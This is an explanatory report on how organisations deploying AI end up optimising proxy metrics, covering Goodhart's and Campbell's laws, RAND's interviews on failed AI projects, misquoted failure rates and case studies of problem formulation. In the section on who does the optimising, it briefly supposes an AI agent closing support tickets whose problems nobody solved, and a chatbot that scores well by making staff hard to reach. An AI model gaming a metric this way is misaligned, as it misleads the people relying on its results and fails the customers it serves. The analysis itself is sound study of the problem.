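# How organisations that deploy AI come to optimise the wrong thing: unclear objectives, proxy metrics and process anchoring

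## Goals, metrics and targets when an organisation adopts AI

Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) usually want some result from it, such as better customer service or cheaper software. These results are hard to describe and harder to measure, so people instead follow an instruction, a number on a dashboard, or the procedure they used before the AI arrived. Any of these can diverge from the result the organisation wants, and it may then spend a good deal of money getting better at the wrong thing. This happens in three main ways: nobody makes clear what the AI is for, people raise a number that does not track what they want, or they hold the AI to an existing procedure regardless of the outcome. These problems predate AI, and the best-known statements of the problem with metrics come from central banking and social policy in the 1970s.

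An invented example will help define the terms. A company that sells boilers runs a support desk, which 10,000 customers a month try to call. It buys a chatbot to handle customers before they reach the phone line. The company wants customers' boilers to work again soon, at a cost it can afford. That is its *goal*: what an organisation wants to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down or can measure it.

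The desk cannot see whether a customer's boiler is working again, so it counts the calls that the chatbot keeps away from staff. This count is a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. In the third month the count is 4,000. It would still be 4,000 if only 2,500 of those customers got their boilers working again and the other 1,500 gave up.

Then the head of the desk promises the team a bonus if the count reaches 6,000 a month by the end of the year. The proxy metric is now also a *target*, a metric that somebody uses to judge or reward people, teams or software, or tells them to raise. The team moves the phone number down two more menus. By December the chatbot keeps 6,000 calls a month away from staff, and 2,600 of those customers have a working boiler. The metric has risen by 2,000, but the number of boilers the chatbot helped to mend has risen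 by only 100.

The company could instead have counted the customers who open the chatbot each week. This is a *usage metric*, which measures how much people use an AI tool. Another common usage metric is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers count to bill for the use of a language model. The share of customers whose boiler still works a week after they asked for help is an *outcome metric*, which measures the result the work is for. An outcome metric is closer to the goal but still incomplete, since customers who have given up may not answer the survey. These labels overlap with "proxy" and "target". Either kind of metric can be a proxy if it stands in for something else, and a manager can turn either into a target by attaching a bonus to it. A usage metric does no harm when the finance department only uses it to forecast the bill.

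### Who does the optimising

How far a metric drifts from the goal depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard people or software search for ways to raise the metric. Who does the searching depends on how the organisation adopts AI.

Suppose the boiler company's own engineers train a model to pick the chatbot's next reply. They have to choose a *target variable*, the quantity that the model learns to predict or maximise, and they choose "conversation ended without a transfer to staff" because the log already contains it. The training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the score. This procedure does most of the optimising, and it uses only the target variable, so whether the boilers work has no effect unless an engineer includes it. The engineers also optimise for the score when they train several versions and keep the best-scoring one,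 and their manager may judge them by that score too.

Many other organisations do not train a model themselves. They buy licences for a general assistant, a language model that can draft letters, summarise documents or write code, and leave staff to work out what it is good for. The supplier has already chosen the target variables, and the people looking for ways to raise a number are now mostly the company's own employees. If a manager ranks the team by how many tokens each person uses, an employee can climb the ranking by doing useful work with the assistant or by requesting summaries that nobody will read. The manager may also have a number to raise if the board has asked for "adoption", and can raise it by making the assistant compulsory.

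AI agents blur this division. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An employee who tells an agent to close as many support tickets as possible delegates the search as well as the work, and the agent may close tickets whose problems nobody has solved.

Training procedures and employees can both optimise a metric, but they respond to different things. A training procedure has no intentions, so a warning or a code of conduct has no effect on it, but changing its target variable redirects it. An employee usually knows a good deal about the goal that the metric leaves out, and so can ignore a silly metric for the customer's sake. The same knowledge makes *gaming* possible, which is knowingly raising a metric in ways that do not serve the goal.

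### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People who discuss these failures nearly always cite Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart was a monetary economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Because they could not control inflation directly, each country tended to target whichever measure of money had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In centralbankonline's *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have weakened them anyway, but finds it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. By chance, an unusually stable relationship might become about as stable as the others, but it would not be expected to become the least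 stable.

The remark dates from a conference in Sydney in July 1975; the Reserve Bank of Australia lists two papers by Goodhart in the conference volumes. Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart meant it as a joke, and describes it as resting on "just some limited empirical observation" with no deeper analysis. Decades later, in an interview that appears in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart was still a little rueful about being better known for a throwaway line than for hundreds of serious articles.

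Goodhart's law was originally a narrower claim than the one it is now known for. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains it with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. If a government tried to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings, couples would marry without them or have children without marrying. The correlation held only under the conditions in which the data were collected, and the policy would change those conditions. Robert Lucas published a closely related argument about economic forecasting in 1976, which economists mostly cite instead. Goodhart claims that his law goes beyond Lucas's argument in one respect, which is that the authorities who set a target also have a reason to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. At the boiler company, the head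 of the desk has little to gain from asking why the count went up.

The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*, says "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a line that FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* traces to page 308. She was rephrasing Keith Hoskin, who gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in a 1996 book chapter on accountability. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students from one another less the more everybody expects them to get one.

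Goodhart regards Strathern's version as the same concept restated, but it seems to claim more. Goodhart wrote about correlations that "tend to" collapse under a policy, whereas Hoskin and Strathern wrote about measures of any kind and left out the "tend to". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that people have stretched the term "perhaps to the point where it is ambiguous what the term means". It is safe to say only that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The slogan does not establish how much less reliable, or under what conditions, which are mathematical as well as empirical questions.

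Campbell's law covers damage to the work being measured as well as to the measure, whereas Goodhart's law covers only damage to the measure. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how governments could test their social programmes, argued that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

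Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both effects. Campbell took the example from Jerome Skolnick's research of the 1960s. Under pressure to raise the rate, officers left some complaints unrecorded or recorded them only after solving the case, which made the statistic unreliable. They also corrupted justice by striking bargains in which burglars caught in the act got lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of those confessions were false. An employment office, a closer parallel to the boiler company, rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews. Campbell took this evidence seriously but fairly called it "predominantly anecdotal".

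For the boiler company, Goodhart's law describes what happened to the count, which no longer says much about working boilers. Campbell's law also takes in the phone number two menus down and the extra customers who gave up looking for it. The short web post *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different* draws the line in the same place, and quotes the psychologist Cat Hicks's view that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. Parker, in *It Can Only Goodhart Happen*, applies this to companies that rank staff by tokens or make AI use compulsory. The essay comes from a firm that sells software-monitoring tools and offers opinion more than data, but the choice of law looks right, because such a ranking can change how people work as well as spoil a statistic. (It also prints Strathern's sentence over the name "Charles Goodhart, 1975", a common slip.)

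Campbell very probably formulated the law before Goodhart, as Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 in the statistics magazine *Significance*. According to the web note *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently*, which reports Rodamar's findings, Campbell presented versions of the law at conferences in May and October 1974, nine months or more before the Sydney meeting. A gap that small is weak evidence on its own, but Campbell's earlier writing strengthens the case. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) warned that reliance on social indicators would "tend to make the indicators themselves the goal of social action", and that politically motivated changes in record keeping would follow once governments used the records in public. *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, which Campbell wrote for talks in 1971 but which appeared in its original form only in 1991, stresses that an indicator's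 validity is likely to shift when society starts to base its decisions on it. This is nearly the same point as Goodhart's, made four years earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell was "arguably" first. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says without that qualification that the two men noticed the problem independently and that Campbell did so first.

### From goal to behaviour

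Both laws start when somebody relies on an existing measure, but much can go wrong before then. An organisation's wishes reach its AI through a chain of four links: somebody has a goal, states it as an objective, picks a metric to show progress towards the objective, and then people or software behave in whatever way raises the metric. Any of these links can break. The breaks look similar from outside, because the metrics look good while customers are dissatisfied, but repairing one does little to repair another.

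Suppose the boiler company never settled its goal. The finance director wants a smaller wage bill, the head of service wants fewer angry customers, and the chief executive wants a chatbot because a competitor has one. No metric will help, because there is no agreed goal for it to represent. Someone with authority has to decide what the chatbot is for, or decide not to buy it.

Sometimes the head of service has a clear goal, but the engineers hear only "get the call volume down". They do exactly that, without gaming anything, and may be proud of the result. Practitioners described misunderstandings of this sort when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, interviewed them about failed AI projects. To fix this, the people who want the result and the people who build the system have to talk until the stated objective matches the goal, and keep talking as the work changes.

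The metric can be wrong even when everyone understands the objective. The engineers know that the chatbot should get boilers working, but the log shows only whether a call reached staff, so they count that. In the third month, before anyone had offered a bonus, 1,500 of the 4,000 calls on the dashboard were already failures. Clarifying the objective would not fix this, and there is no bonus yet to remove. The company needs to measure something closer to the goal, even if that means phoning a sample of customers. Manheim treats specifying metrics closer to the true goal as a separate problem.

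The last break, the one Goodhart's law describes, is in behaviour. The count was a rough guide until the bonus was introduced, and then people found ways to raise it that had nothing to do with boilers. Some were gaming it. Others may have slid into *surrogation*, treating the metric as if it were the goal, with no intention to cheat. Business of Government (2019) gives the example of employees who come to think that the strategy is to maximise survey scores. A training procedure has no intentions or beliefs, but it can produce the same break if replies that make it tedious to reach a person score best on the target variable. Repairing this break requires changing what the bonus rewards, how large it is, who checks the count, or what the training procedure maximises. If the organisation adopts a better metric but keeps the same bonus, people may just look for ways to raise the new one.

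Comparing results from before and after a target is set helps to distinguish a bad metric from bad behaviour. At the boiler company, 62% of the calls on the dashboard were real successes in the third month, before the bonus, and 43% were afterwards. The shortfall in the third month came from the metric itself. The further fall appears to come from what people did once the count was a target, although a company with real data would also have to check whether a cold December had brought in harder faults. An organisation that starts measuring only on the day it announces the target cannot make this comparison.

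Process anchoring means judging or designing AI work by whether it follows an existing procedure instead of by its result. Conformity to the procedure then takes the metric's place in the chain. (The term is unrelated to the anchoring bias of psychology, in which an initial number skews a later estimate.) The boiler company might require the chatbot to ask every customer the twelve questions in the old telephone script, and count a conversation as good if it asked all twelve. Strathern saw something close to this in British universities, where auditors examined the institution's provision for teaching more than the students' education. A procedure can be a sensible stand-in while people do the work, since its steps may exist to catch human mistakes. Checking conformity cannot show whether those steps still serve the goal once software does the work, because a chatbot that asks all twelve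 questions passes whether or not the boiler comes back on.

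## What RAND's interviews found about failed AI projects

Much of what people now say about why AI projects fail comes from 65 interviews with data scientists and engineers, which RAND Corporation researchers conducted between August and December 2023. James Ryseff, Brandon De Bruhl and Sydne Newberry published the results in August 2024 in *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a report from RAND's National Security Research Division. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* reports that the researchers considered public as well as company spending, and noted that the US Department of Defense spends $1.8 billion a year on military AI.

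Every interviewee had at least five years' experience of building AI or machine-learning models. *Enterprise AI Deployment Failures and Outcomes in 2026* (Laurent, 2026), a comparison of failure studies by the founder of an AI consultancy, reports that 50 came from industry and 15 from academia. RAND's researchers used a separate interview template for each group and reported their findings separately. They chose people for their experience, so each interview gives one person's view of many projects, some perhaps years old. This is a good way to learn how projects go wrong, because an engineer can describe what a manager asked for and what the team built instead, but a poor way to learn how often they do, because the researchers did not track the outcomes of a sample of projects.

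### The five causes

The researchers named five root causes, in this order:

1. People misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem that the AI should solve.
2. The organisation lacks the data to train an adequate model.
3. The organisation cares more about using the latest technology than about solving a real problem for its users.
4. The organisation lacks the infrastructure to manage its data and put a finished model to work.
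5. The problem is too hard for AI.

In one example of inadequate data, quoted by ITPro, an online shop recorded which links customers clicked but not what else was on the screen at the time. A model trained on that log cannot learn what customers saw and passed over. Executives may not realise that their data is inadequate. One interviewee said that they "think they have great data because they get weekly sales reports", according to *AI Apocalypse*, a summary on a site for software developers that quotes the report at length. An interviewee also described being told to use AI for its own sake, on data with a few obvious patterns that some if-then rules would have captured. Some interviewees had seen infrastructure problems, where models ran in a test environment but could not go live because they were incompatible with the company's production systems. The researchers blamed attempts to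 solve problems that were too hard on inflated expectations among senior leaders, which salespeople's pitches had encouraged.

In the body of the report, the researchers sorted the industry answers somewhat differently, into leadership-driven failures, bottom-up failures (those that start with the engineers), data failures, underinvestment in infrastructure and immature technology. The leadership group is much broader than the first cause on the list, covering not only miscommunicated purpose but also leaders who expect too much, are unprepared for the cost of cleaning data, or change priorities before a team has finished. One interviewee said that models often go out as "50 percent of what they could have been". The groups also overlap. The engineer who had to use AI where if-then rules would do was following someone else's instruction, although technology-chasing might look like a failing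 of engineers.

The report's most quoted number covers the whole group of leadership failings: 84% of interviewees cited "one or more of these root causes as the primary reason" that AI projects would fail. The percentage almost certainly refers to the 50 interviewees from industry, not to all 65. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) describes it that way, and 42 out of 50 is exactly 84%, while no whole number out of 65 rounds to 84%. So about 42 experienced practitioners put some failing of leadership first. The figure doesn't separate those who had a misunderstood purpose in mind from those who were thinking of impatience or too little money for data work.

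### Why misunderstood purpose ranks first

Within that group, the researchers ranked misunderstandings about a project's intent and purpose first, calling them "the most common reasons for AI project failure" in a passage that *AI Apocalypse* reproduces. They explain that business leaders know what they want but not what a model will do with their request, while the data science team knows what the model will do but lacks the business context to see that the request is slightly off. The project can therefore fail even when both groups do their jobs competently.

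The error is hard to catch because the model may score well. ITPro quotes the researchers as saying that people fail to realise that a model's metrics "do not truly represent the metrics of success for its intended purpose". Their example is an algorithm that sets a product's price when the business really wanted the best profit margin. A misunderstood purpose can survive training, testing and launch because every check uses the same mistaken metric, whereas a shortage of data tends to show early, when the team cannot get a model to work. The report's summary, parts of which IP Carrier (2024) repeats, describes organisations that deploy trained models "optimized for the wrong metrics" or unsuited to the surrounding workflow.

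This finding is good support for the idea that organisations optimise the wrong thing, but it does not distinguish how they come to do so. The first cause covers a manager who never explained the goal, a team that understood the goal but measured it badly, and a model that scores well on a sensible metric but does not fit how the staff work. Such a broad cause is also more likely to rank first than a narrow one such as incompatible production systems, so some of its lead may come from how the researchers drew the categories.

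### Publication as the test of success in academic AI

The 15 academics described a different problem, the pressure to gain prestige and publish. The study reports that people around an academic AI project did not consider it a success if it "did not result in publication". *AI Apocalypse* adds that researchers may therefore prefer a novel but impractical method to a small improvement that would help somebody.

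Publication here is both a target and a proxy metric. The goal is presumably knowledge that other people can build on or use, but that can't be measured when a project ends, so publication is easier to check. If a team spends a year establishing that a promising method fails on hospital records, the finding is useful to hospitals but may be hard to publish. Academics also told RAND's researchers that they struggle to get good real-world data, and they can publish a method that works only on the data they do have.

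Academics who chase papers know that a paper is not the same as a useful result, but they pursue them anyway because they are judged on papers. Clearer communication, the natural remedy for the industry half of the study, would therefore do little for academics. The academic findings illustrate Goodhart's law more clearly than the industry findings, where the effects of ignorance and incentives are hard to separate.

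Fifteen interviews are little evidence for judging a whole field, though, and whether the criticism is fair depends on the goal of the research. Some academic AI research aims at understanding, with no planned application, and for that work a published paper that other researchers can check is a fairly good proxy. The criticism applies most strongly to projects whose funders expected something that works outside the university.

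### How much weight the interviews can bear

Most of the industry interviewees were engineers without management duties. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* lists this and the small sample among the study's limits, and warns that the results may lean towards blaming leaders. This concern is reasonable, because engineers see managers change priorities but are less likely to see the competitor's product launch that prompted the change. Executives asked the same questions might have blamed engineers for overpromising.

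Surveys of other groups partly support this. McClure and Gerdau cite one in which 91% of data leaders at large companies named culture and change management as the main obstacle to becoming "data-driven", and only 9% named technology. These managers agree with RAND's engineers that technology is not the main problem. But blaming culture faults the workforce at least as much as the people in charge, so each group may be blaming the other. In a survey of 67 non-profit US health systems, which Laurent describes, the most frequently cited barrier to deploying AI was immature tools. The answer therefore varies with who gives it, although a barrier to deployment is not quite the same as a cause of failure, and hospitals have unusual safety requirements.

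The lack of a comparison group is a more serious gap. RAND's researchers asked why projects fail, but to tell whether unclear purpose causes failure, we also need to know how common it is among projects that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 projects fail and that 60 of those 80 had an unclear purpose. Interviews about the failures would sound the same however many of the 20 successes also had an unclear purpose, but the conclusion would change. If 15 of them did, clarity made no difference, because 80% of both clear and unclear projects failed. If only 4 did, 94% of the unclear projects failed, against 56% of the clear ones.

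Unclear purpose seems to be common across AI projects generally. InfoQ reports a Rexer Analytics survey that asked machine-learning practitioners whether projects have clearly defined objectives before they start. Twenty-nine percent answered "most of the time" and 26% said this rarely happens. Some of those vaguely defined projects must have succeeded. However, McClure and Gerdau report an S&P Global finding that comes closer to a proper comparison: organisations with above-average failure rates were more likely to report failures of communication and targeting than failures of the technology. Even this finding relies on organisations diagnosing themselves, and one that has just abandoned several projects will probably cite communication problems.

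Two other studies used different methods and reached similar conclusions. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) collected 139 written answers from survey participants about the most critical problem behind project failure. Difficulty in understanding the problem came first, then data quality, then managing expectations. The agreement with RAND's order is encouraging, although the answers again came from practitioners, who may share the engineers' point of view. The definition of failure was also narrower, covering only projects that never led to a released product or were cancelled because they did not deliver the expected results. It would exclude a deployed model that raised the wrong metric for two years, which is the kind of failure that matters most for this report.

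The other study did not rely on memory. Between October 2019 and December 2023, according to Stanford HAI, Arvind Karunakaran, Luca Vendraminelli and Devesh Narayanan embedded themselves with software developers at a multinational fashion company and watched its AI projects as they happened. They could see misunderstandings before anyone knew how a project would end, whereas interviewees who already know that a project failed will look back for a reason. Karunakaran traces the trouble to "these very early stages of interaction" between developers and other employees. A study of one company cannot show how typical that company is, but this one independently supports RAND's account of where the trouble starts.

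The evidence as a whole makes it likely that misunderstandings about a project's purpose are common and cause some projects to fail. It does not establish how many fail for this reason, and the claim that this is the leading cause is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests.

### The 80 percent failure rate

The study is best known for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for information-technology projects without AI. This figure did not come from the interviews. RAND's researchers cite it, with the words "by some estimates", to explain why they thought AI project failures were worth studying. RAND's August 2024 newsletter also introduces the figure with those words.

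Similar estimates had circulated for years. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) opens with two, from the news site VentureBeat and the research firm Gartner, which appear first in the table below. The later figures are from Laurent, who warns that these studies count different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | VentureBeat | Data science projects that never reach production |
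| 80% | Gartner, a forecast for 2022 | Analytics insights that fail to deliver business outcomes |
| Over 80% | "Some estimates", which RAND cites | AI projects that fail |
| At least 30% | Gartner, a 2024 forecast | Generative AI projects that companies abandon after a proof of concept, by the end of 2025 |
| 42% | S&P Global, a 2025 survey | Companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production |
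| 95% | MIT's NANDA initiative, 2025 | Organisations with no measurable return from generative AI |

The two oldest figures are similar but describe different things. A data science project can reach production without helping the business, and an analysis can improve a decision without ever becoming software. Gartner's 80% was also a prediction. The claim that "80% of AI projects fail" merges such numbers and leaves out the definition of failure, which largely determines the rate. The comparison with ordinary IT projects, which implies that about 40% of them fail, has the same weakness because it is meaningful only if both rates use the same definition.

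The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail shows how much the definition of failure can change the result. According to Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, the figure drove down the shares of many technology companies in August 2025. Robert Wiblin later found that 80% of the companies surveyed in the MIT report had never piloted a custom AI tool, so most of the "failures" were companies that had not run a pilot. Laurent reports that 20% reached the pilot stage and 5% reached production. This means a quarter of the companies that ran a pilot succeeded, which is still a low rate but five times the one the headline implies.

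### Figures that RAND did not find

Press reports soon presented the 80% estimate as a research finding. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributed it to "research by the RAND Corporation" and changed the comparison from IT projects to technology start-ups. State of AI, a website that catalogues patterns of failure, also presents the 80% as RAND's own estimate. MyBusinessFuture, a German business site, gives the rate as 80.3% and attributes it to a RAND "meta-analysis" of 65 company AI initiatives. RAND's researchers interviewed 65 people and did not do a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. A rate of 80.3% is also impossible for 65 initiatives, because 52 failures would be 80.0% and 53 would be 81.5%.

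Several writers have misreported RAND's 84% figure, which is the share of interviewees who named leadership as the main cause of AI project failure. *Why 84% of AI projects fail* (Vyborov, 2025) credits RAND with the finding that "84% of AI implementation failures are leadership-driven, not technical", which turns a share of people into a share of failures. If 42 of 50 doctors say that smoking is the main cause of a disease, it does not follow that smoking caused 84% of the cases. By the end of the article, Vyborov is using the figure as a failure rate, contrasting "the 84% who fail" with the 10% who succeed. McClure and Gerdau report the figure correctly as a share of interviewees, but three sections later they write of 84% of failures. Laurent quotes RAND's original sentence, then concludes that 84% of the causes that practitioners cited had to do with leadership. That would be a third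 quantity, because an interviewee can cite several causes.

A second, unrelated 84% figure has also been attributed to RAND. TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* reported as a RAND finding that 84% of business leaders expect AI to have a significant effect on their organisation, while only 14% of organisations feel fully ready for it. Fraunhofer USA, the American arm of the German research organisation, credits that 84% to the AI Readiness Index of the network-equipment company Cisco. A source that cites RAND for an 84% figure could therefore mean either one.

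### Which findings depend on the AI of 2023

The interviews ended in December 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. People with five years' experience by then had started by 2018, when an organisation that wanted AI generally had to train a model on its own data. McClure and Gerdau cite a later survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG that put adoption of agents at 35%.

The fifth cause, problems too hard for AI, is the most out of date. AI can now do a great deal that it could not do in 2023, so the interviewees' views of its limits are no guide to its limits today. The researchers also complained that leaders expect results in weeks when the work takes months. That was fair about training a model from scratch, but a small team with a general model and a coding agent may well have something working in weeks.

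The findings on data and infrastructure still hold, but more narrowly. A company that buys a general assistant does not have to collect thousands of training examples, and the supplier runs the model. But the online shop's log still lacks the items that customers passed over, and a better model cannot recover that missing data. An agent also needs correct records and permission to use the company's systems. Connecting it to older software therefore brings back some of the difficulty of moving a model from test to production.

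Misunderstood purpose is the cause of failure that depends least on the technology, because it arises from what people tell one another before any model runs. In the projects that RAND's interviewees described, a manager explained the goal to a data scientist, who turned it into something a model could optimise. A manager can now type the objective straight into an agent, which removes a step at which the purpose could get lost, but also removes the person most likely to ask whether the requested metric is the one the manager cares about. Laurent reports that in June 2025 Gartner predicted companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, partly because of unclear business value. A forecast is weak evidence, but unclear business value is close to the cause that RAND's engineers put first.

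## Objectives that are unclear or badly communicated

An objective is badly communicated when the person who specifies a task for an AI system does not understand the goal of the people who commissioned it. That person may be a data scientist choosing a target variable or an employee typing an instruction to an agent. Either can do the job exactly as asked and still deliver something the commissioner has no use for.

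Other failures also end in working software that nobody wants. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the manager who commissioned the work, if shown the specification on the first day, would agree that it describes what the business wants. If the team has misunderstood, the manager says no. A manager with a clear but mistaken goal says yes, and the problem appears later. UQ Business School's *Question the hype* has an example from Doug Gray, a data scientist who has worked for several airlines. To speed up boarding, one airline's data team used cameras in the jet bridge to estimate the volume of each carry-on bag. The team worked on what the airline had asked for, but faster boarding was not a business priority. If the goal changes midway, the manager says yes on the first day and no six months later. If the stakeholders never agreed on a goal, the answer depends on which manager sees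 the specification.

This test is hard to run afterwards. A manager who dislikes the finished system has some reason to say that the team misunderstood the goal, while the team has some reason to say that the manager changed it. The RAND interviews, in which misunderstood purpose ranked first among the causes of failure, probably mix these cases together.

### What a misunderstanding costs: a price example

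In RAND's pricing example, as ITPro quotes it, the business really needs the price with the "greatest profit margin". For illustration, suppose a firm sells 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and each unit costs 20 to make. Its profit is the margin on each unit multiplied by the number of units, or (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*).

| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Margin per unit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
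| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 70 | 700 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 79 | 79 |

Suppose a product costs 20 per unit to make and sells 100 − *p* units at price *p*. A data scientist who thinks the firm wants to sell as many units as it can without making a loss will set the price at 20, and the firm will make no profit. One who thinks it wants the most revenue will choose 50. Revenue is *p* times (100 − *p*), and because these two numbers always add up to 100, their product is greatest when they are equal. The most profitable price is 60. Profit is the margin, *p* − 20, times the quantity, 100 − *p*, and these add up to 80, so profit peaks when both are 40.

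RAND's corrected objective is itself ambiguous. "Profit margin" can loosely mean total profit, but it more often means profit per unit or profit as a share of the price. Both of these keep rising as the price approaches 100, where the firm sells nothing. The percentage margin, for example, rises from 60% at a price of 50 to about 80% at 99. Software that maximised either measure would set the price at 99, the highest whole-number price at which anybody still buys, and total profit would fall from 1,600 to 79. RAND's researchers surely meant total profit, and most human readers would read it that way, but a training procedure uses only the formula it is given.

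So confusing revenue with profit costs this firm 100, about 6% of what it could have earned, while taking the correction literally costs it 95%. How minor a mistake sounds is a poor guide to how much money it will lose. An accuracy test would catch neither mistake, because every row of the table relies on an equally good demand forecast.

### How a business wish becomes a target variable

In the price example, the whole error is in one phrase. In a real project, the objective is more likely to change in small steps, each of which looks reasonable to the people involved, as they turn a broad business aim into a question that a model can answer with data. Researchers call this work *problem formulation*.

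Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe one such project in detail. One of the two worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company from June to November 2017, and interviewed colleagues more than 50 times along the way. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold "leads" to car dealers. A lead was the contact and financial details of a person who wanted to buy a car on credit but had a poor credit score or a short credit history. The objective changed as follows:

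1. CarCorp wanted dealers to keep buying from it. Its project manager expected better leads to achieve this, and asked for data science to improve their quality.
2. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They could all accept that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they settled on whether the person could get finance.
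3. Dealers had different rules for approving finance, so the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. The model would learn from dealers' past decisions.
4. Few dealers shared those decisions with CarCorp, since they had little to gain by it, and the data scientists concluded that they could not train a model on so few. The business team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily with dealers.
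5. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads. These came as ranges, such as 476 to 525, and different suppliers drew the ranges differently. According to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the analysts proposed just two classes. The target variable was now whether a person's score was above 500.

The model did not work because too many leads fell between 476 and 525, a range that straddles the cut-off, where its predictions were little better than chance. Adding free tax data by postal area did not improve the model. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau, but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first. About two months later, the company halted the project.

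Nobody in this story misheard anybody. The business side proposed or accepted most of the steps, and Passi and Barocas call the result a "negotiated translation", one that depends on people's judgement and on the data they happen to have. Yet the final objective would have treated people quite differently from the earlier one. Take an applicant with a score of 480 whom one particular dealer would have been glad to finance. A matching model could send that applicant to that dealer. With the cut-off, no dealer ever hears of the applicant, and CarCorp loses a lead that it could have sold. (Passi and Barocas do not think matching is obviously fairer, because it would also reproduce whatever prejudices the dealers already had.)

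The people involved may not notice how far they have moved from the original aim. When the business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another. This is a fair account of why the last version failed, but he was no longer describing the project by what it was meant to achieve. The model never went live, so the case cannot show how much damage the cut-off would have done.

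More recent interviews suggest why objectives tend to move in this direction. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they had chosen target variables. The participants cared about validity, meaning whether the variable captures what they want to know, but they weighed it against how well a model could predict the variable, how simple it was, how easily it would transfer to another site, and what it would cost. They were flexible about validity and often much stricter about prediction. One would go ahead with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There is no comparable number for validity. If a model scores 0.65 when predicting the variable the organisation cares about and 0.8 when predicting a related one,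 a rule like this favours the related one.

Some objectives did not come from the commissioner. One participant, working on a model for university admissions, suggested predicting whether applicants' college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that threshold for similar models. The study cannot establish how common these habits are, because it had only 15 participants, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks. But six years earlier, in a different industry, the CarCorp team had done something similar when it replaced dealers' decisions with credit scores.

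### Two projects at one fashion company

CarCorp's objective drifted because the data ran short. In the Stanford fieldwork at a fashion company, the obstacle was finding out what the business wanted. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Vendraminelli, Narayanan and Karunakaran, 2024) compares two projects by the same developers at the company, called Weave in the paper. The developers usually started from a vague brief that described an operational problem or named a metric to improve. They had no authority over the employees who understood the work, so they could not make anyone explain it.

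The project that succeeded ran from May 2020 to May 2022. Each week Weave distributed about 5,000 products among some 180 North American stores, and executives wanted fewer stores with too much stock or too little. Ten employees, known as allocators, decided what went where. They all reported to one manager, who emailed each of them to tell them to offer the developers interview slots. The allocators worked in much the same way, and they all complained that the sales forecasts on their screens were poor and that they often had to override them. The developers therefore replaced the forecasting method with a neural network and left the screens as they were. Allocation decisions measurably improved in a trial with a few allocators in the summer of 2021, and Weave gave the tool to all the allocators by early 2022.

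The second project began in July 2021. Executives wanted a tool to improve "retail productivity", the relation between a store's sales and its payroll. Vendraminelli and colleagues give the ratio as sales to payroll in one place and as payroll to sales in another, so a good store would score high on one definition and low on the other. The developers began with the retail finance managers, who sat in the same office. These managers suspected that some store managers lacked the skill to schedule staff efficiently, and the developers set out to learn how scheduling worked.

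Three groups had different ideas of a good schedule. Finance managers wanted payroll to stay below a set percentage of sales. District managers wanted staff in the store when customers were likely to come in. Store managers cared most about keeping their experienced employees happy, and gave them the full 40 hours a week even though the contracts allowed as few as 30. Finance had already commissioned a spreadsheet that capped each store's weekly hours, but store managers treated it as a formality. One store manager showed the developers a week in which the cap was 1,814 hours and the store had scheduled 2,116.

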